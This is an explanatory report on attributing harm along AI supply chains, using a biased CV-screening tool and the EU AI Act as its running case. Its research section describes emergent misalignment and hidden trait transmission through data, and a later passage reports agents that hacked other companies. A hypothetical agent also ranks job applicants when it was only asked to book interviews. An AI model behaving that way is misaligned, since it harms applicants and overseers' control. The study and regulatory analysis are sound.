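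Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 hiring tools, of which 20 use a defective model. It would correctly identify about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 others, so more than a third of the flagged tools would not use the defective model. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their test as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

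A tester who can read a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has better evidence. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of weights. In a test of 15 models against eight possible parents, it identified all 13 real relationships and wrongly reported none among the other 107 pairs. The benchmark is small, and zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of almost 3%. The tool can also estimate what share of a merged model's weights came from each parent. Those shares don't measure responsibility, since a parent that supplied a fifth of the weights could have supplied most of the bias.

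The model provider's own training records can provide stronger statistical evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that language models retain more of the text they saw late in training. If the provider shuffled its training data, an unrelated model's predictions should match the order of that data only by chance. In tests of over 40 fine-tuned models, the probability of finding such a strong match by chance was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The paper also finds that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its descendant, so tests that only compare outputs can mislead.

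This method works best for a provider that wants to prove someone copied its model. After a harm, the provider may prefer not to establish the connection to its model, and if the model is closed, nobody else knows the order of its training data.

The applicant could not run any of these tests herself. An authority could, but it would need the vendor to give it access to the language model inside the tool, because a tool that only returns a score cannot answer multiple-choice questions. Both Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues assume that the company is not trying to defeat the test. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

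### Finding the stage that introduced a behaviour

An investigator who identifies the underlying model knows whom to ask, but not whether that model was at fault. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well outside the intended task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

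Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment". Because of it, a vendor could introduce a behaviour that nobody would predict from reading the vendor's training data.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured the effect more systematically. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice, producing 104 modified models. They then gave each original and its modified versions the same prompts, drawn from a set of 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including discrimination and deception. They left out prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning, because a model trained to give bad financial advice would be expected to give it.

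For each behaviour, they calculated:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that discriminated in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would have a shift of 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Dividing the increase by the largest possible increase makes behaviours with different starting rates easier to compare.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control versions on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no shift, which indicates that the bad answers caused the change rather than fine-tuning in general.

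The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. For discrimination alone, the figures were −0.001 and 0.698. The same training data therefore had a large effect on one model and practically none on another. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached fewer parts of Qwen3.8-27B, so the small shift does not necessarily mean that the model is safer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's answers after narrow fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. If a behaviour depends on both the original model and the fine-tuning, it may be wrong to say that either stage alone introduced it.

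The size of the effect is uncertain. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but their average shift in discrimination was 0.18. A vendor that relied on those questions would have missed this shift. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect how researchers build their datasets and tests. An investigator therefore has to test the model in question rather than assume that it changed because others did.

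The choice of foundation model also matters in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared how 14 models screened paired applications from Black and white candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points. The newer models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. A vendor could therefore reverse its tool's bias by switching foundation models, without changing its own hiring records.

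*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even if the modifier does not intend it. The paper reports surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification caused concrete harm. One possible reason is that causation is hard to prove.

The source of a harm may be a model that nobody listed as part of the supply chain. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. If a vendor buys synthetic training data, its own model could therefore acquire a fault from the model that generated the data, and inspecting the data might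 not reveal it.

### Comparing the model before and after modification

Running the same inputs through the original and modified models is the most direct way to see what a modifier changed. The finished tool scores the applicant 8 points higher when the gap in their CV is filled in, so its penalty for the gap is 8 points. If the same test on the original model showed a 3-point penalty, the penalty grew by 5 points during fine-tuning.

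This partly separates the two companies' contributions, but it only measures the net change. The fine-tuning might have erased the original 3-point penalty and taught the model a new one worth all 8 points. To check, the vendor could repeat the fine-tuning with records from recruiters who did not penalise gaps, much like Domingues and colleagues' controls. If the new tool still deducted 3 points, that penalty probably came from the foundation model. The vendor would have to pay for another round of training and find a way to make the original general-purpose model produce scores on the same scale.

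The comparison is also unreliable if the tester uses an original other than the one that was fine-tuned. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited models for recommending jobs and candidates, using a score on which lower values mean more gender bias. One fine-tuned model scored 0.18 lower than its own original, which is good evidence that fine-tuning increased the bias. A larger fine-tuned model scored 0.19 lower than the smaller original, which the audit used because it had not tested the larger original. That difference could come from the fine-tuning, the size of the model or both.

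Even when compared with the right original, a model may give worse answers because it has become less competent. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift in Domingues and colleagues' study, also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between training runs. They also used other language models to judge the answers, which can introduce errors.

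A comparison of models cannot show what happens after the model produces a score, such as whether the employer set a sensible cut-off or whether anyone checked the rejections.

### Dividing the harm between several faults

Suppose an investigator has overcome all these problems and can measure the effect of every fault. In this invented example, the foundation model has one fault (B), the vendor's fine-tuning has another (F), and the employer does not check the tool's rejections (D, for deployment). The investigator runs the system with every combination of faults and counts the wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants.

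| Faults present | Wrongful rejections per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| B | 2 |
| F | 4 |
| D | 0 |
| B and F | 6 |
| B and D | 8 |
| F and D | 10 |
| B, F and D | 24 |

The missing check harms nobody if the scores are sound, but it lets through errors that a person would otherwise have caught.

One way to measure each fault's contribution is to remove it and see how far the number of wrongful rejections falls. Correcting the foundation model reduces the number from 24 to 10, so B gets 14. Correcting the fine-tuning reduces it to 8, so F gets 16, and adding a check reduces it to 6, so D gets 18. Each figure is the number of rejections that one company could have prevented, but together they add up to 48, twice the number that occurred.

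The total is too high because this method counts joint effects more than once. B and F, each acting alone, cause 6 wrongful rejections in total. Combining D with B adds 6 more, as does combining D with F, and the last 6 occur only when all three faults are present. Removing either fault in a pair eliminates the pair's joint effect, so the method counts those 12 rejections twice. It counts the last 6 three times, so the sum is 6 + 24 + 18 = 48.

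The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. It is the average amount a fault increases the harm when the faults are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order in which the faults are added | B adds | F adds | D adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, F, D | 2 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
| B, D, F | 2 | 16 | 6 | 24 |
| F, B, D | 2 | 4 | 18 | 24 |
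| F, D, B | 14 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| D, B, F | 8 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| D, F, B | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Average | 7 | 9 | 8 | 24 |

The averages must add up to 24 because every order starts with no harm and ends with all of it. In effect, the method divides each joint effect equally among the faults that produce it.

That equal division is an assumption, and shares that add up are not necessarily fair. The employer could argue that its share of 8 is too large, because its fault would have done no harm with a sound tool. The other companies could argue that it should bear more, because a simple check would have prevented 18 of the 24 wrongful rejections. The calculation also ignores what each company knew and what it would have cost to prevent the harm.

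The shares even depend on how many companies take part. Suppose the fine-tuning fault arises only because one company supplied biased records and another failed to check them before training. The system and the harm are unchanged, but the Shapley value now assigns these two companies 5.5 each. Their combined share is 11, compared with 9 for a single vendor, and the model provider's and employer's shares each fall to 6.5.

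The rejected applicant would have got an interview if either penalty had been removed. Each company therefore caused her whole loss if the test is whether the loss would have happened without that company's fault. If the two penalties are the only faults, the Shapley value assigns each company half of the loss, although one took off 3 points and the other 5. Dividing the loss in proportion to the points would give a 3 to 5 split. The figures alone are not enough to choose between these divisions, so the law needs its own rules for sharing liability.

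In practice, an investigator would rarely have the figures. Testing every combination of three faults requires eight versions of the system, and ten faults would require 1,024. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a fault-free foundation model and perhaps train one.

### What records exist

All of these methods depend on records or access that companies control. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model providers on whether they publicly disclosed 100 kinds of information about themselves and their main models. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, and the average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged.

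Some of the items bear directly on tracing harm.

| Information | Use in an investigation | Companies disclosing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | Shows what changed and when | 13 |
| Models from which this one derives | Identifies contributors further upstream | 7 |
| Size of the training data | Gives basic information about the training | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | Shows which faults the provider looked for | 4 |
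| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | Allows an independent check | 1 |
| Detailed statistics on the amount of use | Helps to estimate how many people a fault affected | 0 |

The index covers public disclosure, so a low score does not prove that a company lacks the records. The company may keep them confidential or share them only with customers and regulators. EU law requires some documentation that companies need not publish. But the applicant and her lawyer would usually have to start with what is public.

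Usage logs, which record a system's inputs and outputs, are probably the most useful evidence about an individual case. A model provider can log the requests that reach it through an API, but not what a vendor does with a downloaded copy. Anthropic's published analysis of a million conversations with its own assistant shows how much a company can learn when it runs the service itself. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lacked information from deployers about how much customers used their models and for what.

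In the hiring chain, the model provider might have the CV text and the model's output, the vendor might have the score and the version of the tool that produced it, and the employer might have the record of the rejection. An investigator would have to match these records, and any of the companies could have deleted its part by then.

Rerunning the applicant's case would require the exact CV, the same version of the model and the instructions it was given. A change log can show that the provider has since updated the model, but it does not provide the old version. At least six of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. If the provider has withdrawn the version that scored her CV and nobody else has a copy, the vendor can test only its successor, which may treat gaps differently.

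## When a change to a model moves legal duties under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, so applying it does not require measuring how much each company contributed to a harm. But a company that changes someone else's product can move into a role with more duties. The Act has no separate role for modifiers, so a company that fine-tunes a model either becomes a provider or keeps the role it already had. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), by contrast, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers, integrators and deployers.

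### Duties attached to each role

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which companies count as model providers. The main indicator is the amount of computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The Act normally covers a model if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", a term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models, and its provider has further duties.

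For finished systems, the duties depend mainly on the use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk ones.

| Role | In the hiring example | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that trained the foundation model | Document the model for the authorities; inform companies that build on it; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
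| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same company, if its model is large enough | Also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The vendor | Manage risks, check data quality, document the system, allow for human oversight, ensure accuracy, complete a conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 |
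| Deployer of a high-risk system | The employer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, tell applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The vendor of a hiring tool carries it out without an outside inspector. The resulting document is important because it describes the system against which anyone will later judge a change.

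### Three ways to become a provider

Under Article 25(1), another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the easiest case to recognise. A recruitment agency that sells a vendor's tool under its own name takes on the provider's duties without changing any code, although the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. The agency may know nothing about how the vendor trained the tool, so it would be wise to get the documentation first.

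A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that this definition survived the 2026 amendments. (The Product Liability Directive has its own definition.)

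Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition of a substantial modification to a hiring tool similar to the one that rejected the applicant. The paper was written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. In the example, a retailer buys a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking outside candidates for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess its own employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and need a new conformity assessment, though it would not have to repeat tests on parts that the changes don't affect.

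Schnurr then describes four smaller changes and does not say which side of the line they fall on.

| Change | What stays the same | What may shift |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies | Data and functions | The range of people whom the tool affects |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | The kind of data | Accuracy for different demographic groups |
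| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Code and training data | Who makes the shortlist |
| The vendor switches to a newer foundation model | The tool's purpose | The accuracy of the scores |

Whether a change makes the employer the provider often depends on what the vendor's initial conformity assessment covered. If it covered cut-offs from 50 to 90, an employer that moves the cut-off from 70 to 60 is making a foreseen change. If the vendor tested only a cut-off of 70, the employer has more reason to worry that it has become the provider. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice because it determines who has to reassess the tool later. A vendor with little bargaining power may assess a wide range of settings to please its customers, while a vendor with more power can leave the risk with them.

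The switch to a newer foundation model is the hardest of the four to regard as routine, because the results of *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggest that it could reverse the tool's bias. The vendor is already the provider, so its duties would not pass to anyone else, but the switch might require a new assessment.

Live testing raises a similar problem. Suppose the vendor tests a new version on one in ten applicants. Schnurr notes that this could count either as product development, which the Act largely exempts, or as use of a modified system. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the new version's scores determine whether those applicants get an interview. Treating the test as use of a modified system therefore seems better where the scores have real effects.

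#### A change of purpose without a change of software

In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and receives a ranked shortlist. By giving the chat system a high-risk purpose, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system itself.

Other uses are less clear. An employer might license the same chat system as an assistant for all its staff. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but use it to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers.

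Under draft Commission guidelines of May 2026, software that points a person to relevant data may be doing only preparatory work, whereas software that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Summaries would then usually fall outside the high-risk rules, and rankings would fall inside them. A side-by-side comparison of two candidates could fall inside or outside, depending on how far it evaluates them.

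The draft guidelines also affect the company that supplies the assistant. A system's intended purpose is the use described in the provider's own instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, and the provider has high-risk duties from the start. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote the excluded use, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* in the legal newsletter datalawgy.

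Providers therefore have a strong incentive to clearly and consistently rule out using the assistant for hiring. An employer that uses it to rank applicants anyway takes on the provider's duties. This is broadly similar to the test in Borelli and Berlusconi, which places responsibility on whoever decided the matter. Here, the employer decided how the system would be used. But the employer may not have the information it needs to fulfil a provider's duties.

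### A hospital with four linked systems

The three triggers all look for one company that changed one system. Schnurr's hospital example shows how a change can cause harm without activating any of them. The hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

1. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
2. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious if A's risk score is high.
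3. System C monitors patients on the ward. It uses tighter alarm limits for those whom A rated high-risk and looser ones for the rest, to avoid too many false alarms.
4. System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimate of whether a patient will deteriorate.

The provider of System A recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had described this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C validated their systems with A's old scores, and C may now perform worse even though C itself has not changed.

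For example, suppose C uses tight limits for anyone with a risk score above 10%. An 82-year-old who would have scored 12% before the update now scores 9%. The new score is more accurate, but C's vendor chose the 10% threshold by studying patients with the old scores, and found that patients like this one needed close monitoring. C now applies the looser limits and raises the alarm later, so D, which relies on C, may free the bed too soon.

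In *Mediocurso*, the court could trace the unlawful decision back to an inadequate meeting in Portugal. But an investigator who traced the patient's harm back to System A would find an improvement that its provider was allowed to make, so any fault lies in how the systems fit together.

Schnurr does not settle who should be responsible for the harm. The hospital seems best placed to prevent it, because the hospital connected the systems and is the only party that deals with all four vendors. It could, for example, require notice of every update and rerun a set of test cases before accepting it. Yet the Act treats the hospital as the deployer of four separate systems, each of which complies with the rules. One could argue that the combination is a new system that the hospital has put into service for its own use, which would make the hospital a provider. The hospital would then have a duty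 to assess the whole, but that would be a heavy burden to impose for linking products that vendors sell to be linked.

Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would catch a hiring tool that drifts a little every month. This would help the patient only if the check also covered the other systems that receive the updated scores. The Commission's draft guidelines discuss components that jointly influence a decision, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, but they concern whether a system is high-risk, not whether a change to it is substantial.

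### An agent that drifts into hiring

Unlike the update to System A in the hospital, Schnurr's last difficult case involves a change that nobody decided to make. The provider of a general-purpose assistant adds agentic features that let it plan, use other software and act with little supervision. A company connects the assistant to its internal systems, and the assistant starts doing things that serve a high-risk purpose, although nobody chose to use it for that.

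For instance, a manager might ask the agent to fill five interview slots for a vacancy. The agent finds 300 applications in a shared folder and ranks them to pick five. The manager thought this was a scheduling task, and the provider never offered the agent for recruitment.

Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and Schnurr considers it a poor fit for purposes that emerge from the system's own behaviour. Either company could arguably be held responsible. The employer gave the agent access to the applications and could have blocked that access. The provider designed an agent that would rank people when asked to book meetings, and could have made it stop and ask. CERRE (2025) observes that agentic AI shifts much of the relevant risk to choices about deployment, which suggests that the employer should be responsible. That is reasonable for access to files,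 which the employer controls, but much less so for behaviour that only the provider can test across many customers.

### What companies must tell each other

A company that becomes a provider needs information from those further up the chain. Three provisions deal with this.

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a foundation model to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation should give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and help them meet their own duties, but the provider can protect its trade secrets. In the hiring chain, the vendor would receive the documentation, but the employer and the applicant would not. It would show the 3-point penalty only if the model provider had tested for something similar. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from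 this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 25(4) of the Act requires suppliers to the provider of a high-risk system to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help they will give. Recital 88 mentions suppliers involved in training, retraining, testing and integration. The company that sold the vendor a bias-testing service would therefore need such an agreement.

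Article 25(2) applies when one of the three triggers has made another company the provider. The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information and the technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect, especially for the conformity assessment. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

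Schnurr points out that Article 25(4) has no matching exception. If the maker of a chat system forbids its use in hiring and a company builds a hiring tool on it anyway, the maker owes no cooperation under Article 25(2) but might still owe some as the supplier of a component. It would be odd if the maker had to assist a use it had prohibited. But if a prohibition in the small print ended every duty, suppliers could routinely include one and leave their customers without the information they need.

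A larger gap is that, according to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a modifier to tell the original provider about a modification. It is also unclear whether providers must watch for modifications, which would be difficult for a company that serves thousands of customers through an API. The rules on cooperation therefore work only if the companies know about the modification. In the hospital, the vendor of System C might never hear that System A had changed.

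CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes passing information through existing contracts, since the provider of a high-risk system may be unable to identify every supplier further up. Companies would publish some information, share some in confidence and give the most sensitive material only to regulators. The AI Office would offer voluntary model contract terms. This approach is practical and fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that companies can see little beyond their direct partners. Its weakness is that if one company fails to pass on a warning, nobody below it will know about it. Voluntary terms will also do little for a small vendor whose supplier offers only standard terms.

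Legislators considered stronger duties when they amended the Act in 2026. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duties of cooperation to model providers and to allow penalties for breaches. This position was taken during negotiations, so it does not show what the final amendments require.

Unlike the visa ruling, these provisions give the affected person nothing directly. Information passes between companies, and the applicant still depends on the employer for an explanation.

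### The one-third test for modified models

The triggers in Article 25(1) concern systems. A company can also become the provider of a foundation model by modifying one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as a sign of such a change.

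For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP. A vendor that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ FLOP, 1/30,000 of the original computation, would need to use 10,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A common approximation shows why:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

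If the vendor retrains the whole model, the number of parameters stays the same and cancels out of the comparison. The test is then whether the vendor used more than a third as much data as the original provider. Suppose the original training used 15 trillion tokens and a typical CV has 1,000. The fine-tune of 10²¹ FLOP would correspond to 500,000 CVs, and the vendor would need 5 billion to reach the threshold, far more than any hiring vendor has.

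Those who modify a model often don't know how much computation the original provider used. If they also cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant general threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for others.

| Original training | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP (systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
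| 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (no systemic risk) | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |

In the second row, the threshold is 50 times lower for the original provider's customers if the provider does not disclose the model's training compute. A modifier that used 10²³ FLOP would then count as a model provider only because it lacked that figure. This gives modifiers a reason to demand the figure, but it gives the original provider no reason to disclose it.

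A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, and its copyright policy has to cover only that data. However, if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the additional duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) emphasises that the test does not apply to the original provider. However much further training the original provider does, the result counts as the same model.

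It may be unclear who made the modification. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when a vendor fine-tunes a model through an API. A company can also become a model's provider without modifying it, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company sells a system containing the model there.

The current version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) appears to be that of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but the Commission's own page still gave the 2025 date on 1 May 2026, and the 10²³ FLOP criterion that Mayer Brown describes is the one from 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases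 its enforcement on them, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

### Does computation track risk?

CERRE argues that computation may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers make more use of distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models. Distillation, for example, can transfer much of a large model's ability to a small one whose own training takes little computation.

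Domingues and colleagues' experiments support this objection, because measuring the amount of training could not have predicted that the same data would affect some models much more than others. The loss of safeguards that Williams and colleagues warn about can also happen with far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

The Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy and that few modifications currently meet the threshold. It describes the test as mainly forward-looking. It argues that the conditions should be simple to check because many companies have to work out whether they are model providers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a spokesperson who made the same point about the 10²³ FLOP criterion.

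A test based on computation lets a modifier calculate before it starts whether it will have duties. If the test were a change in capabilities or risk, the modifier would have to change the model and evaluate it thoroughly to find out. The *Iccrea Banca* case showed what can happen when a party has to guess how a court will classify its situation. A vague test would also burden small companies most, since they would either pay for legal advice or avoid improving the models they use.

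It also matters less for high-risk uses that few modifiers exceed the one-third compute threshold. The hiring vendor is far below it, but is still the provider of a high-risk system and will have to examine its data and test its tool. Its fine-tuning added a 5-point penalty for gaps in a CV, which hardly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so even a perfect measure of those three things would have missed it. The rules for high-risk systems are the right place to catch this kind of fault.

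The test is weakest for a company that removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model for anyone to download. If the company used little computation and did not build a high-risk system, neither set of rules clearly makes it a provider. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative", so it could still find such a change significant, but a company reading the guidelines would not expect this.

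CERRE's alternative is "value-chain neutrality", together with more cooperation and information-sharing once products are on the market. This has merit as a principle for reform, but a fine-tuner cannot use it to determine whether it has duties. The Commission has said it may in future use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it could also use them to compare a modified model with the original. For changes to high-risk systems, Schnurr recommends general criteria, numerical thresholds where they are feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not count. EU guidance on medical software already uses worked examples and a flowchart.

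A similar combination could work for models. The one-third line would remain the default, and a short list would name changes that count however little computation they use, such as deliberately removing safeguards. This would keep most of the certainty and close the most obvious gap, but someone would still have to decide whether a safeguard had been deliberately removed or only weakened by accident.

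### Later dates and missing guidance

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law of 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and late preparations by member states as reasons. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the first harmonised standard had just appeared and the others were still in development.

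As Mayer Brown explains, the high-risk rules will cover a system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's introductory text treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. If the vendor sells its hiring tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the tool could stay outside the rules for years. The vendor may hesitate to fix the penalty for gaps if doing so would bring the whole tool under the Act.

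Companies therefore have good reason to want to know what counts as a substantial modification. The Commission promised guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the value chain, in a list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the value-chain guidelines were due to be developed in 2026. LexisNexis says the Commission has since "de-prioritised" some of its work on the Act, but does not make clear whether that work will still appear in 2026. Neither set of guidelines appears to have been published by early December 2026.

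## Who supervises which part of the chain

More than one authority usually enforces the AI Act across an AI supply chain. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that each member state appoints at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules on AI systems, while the AI Office supervises foundation models. In July 2026 the EU put the AI Office in sole charge of some finished systems, so the authority responsible for a hiring tool now depends on which company made it.

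### What the AI Office controls

Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. The two are legally the same body, because the Act defines a reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. It can also request that the provider reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

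Enforcement of the AI Act has begun. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. Staffing may be a constraint, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The amended Act promises the AI Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so more staff are not guaranteed.

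Before the amendments, the AI Office could already monitor a system if one provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. Article 75(1), in the official text of the European Union, now makes it "exclusively competent" for:

- systems based on a foundation model, where both were "developed by the same provider, or by providers forming part of the same undertaking" (roughly, the same corporate group);
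- systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine.

National authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, even where one group made both the model and the system. They also still supervise systems that police, border authorities and some financial institutions provide. The introductory text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies these exceptions mainly on the ground that some sectors already have specialised supervision.

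### Two hiring tools on the same model

If the model provider started selling its own hiring tool that penalised gaps in a CV exactly as the vendor's does, the two tools would have different supervisors.

| | Model provider's own tool | Vendor's tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the foundation model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Who supervises the hiring tool | AI Office | National authority |
| Who supervises the employer | National authority | National authority |
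| Who receives the provider's reports of serious incidents | AI Office, which informs a national authority | National authority |
| Which courts review an order about the tool | EU courts | National courts |

The AI Office supervises the employer only if the employer is also the tool's provider or belongs to the provider's group. Otherwise, a complaint that the employer never checked the scores would go to a national authority, even if the AI Office supervised the tool.

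Supervision is divided according to corporate structure, not the risk to applicants. If the model provider bought the vendor, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of the vendor's tool, even if the software stayed the same. The same could happen if the vendor fine-tuned the model so extensively that it became the provider of the modified model. Both conclusions are inferences from the wording of Article 75, which does not address what happens to a national investigation already under way.

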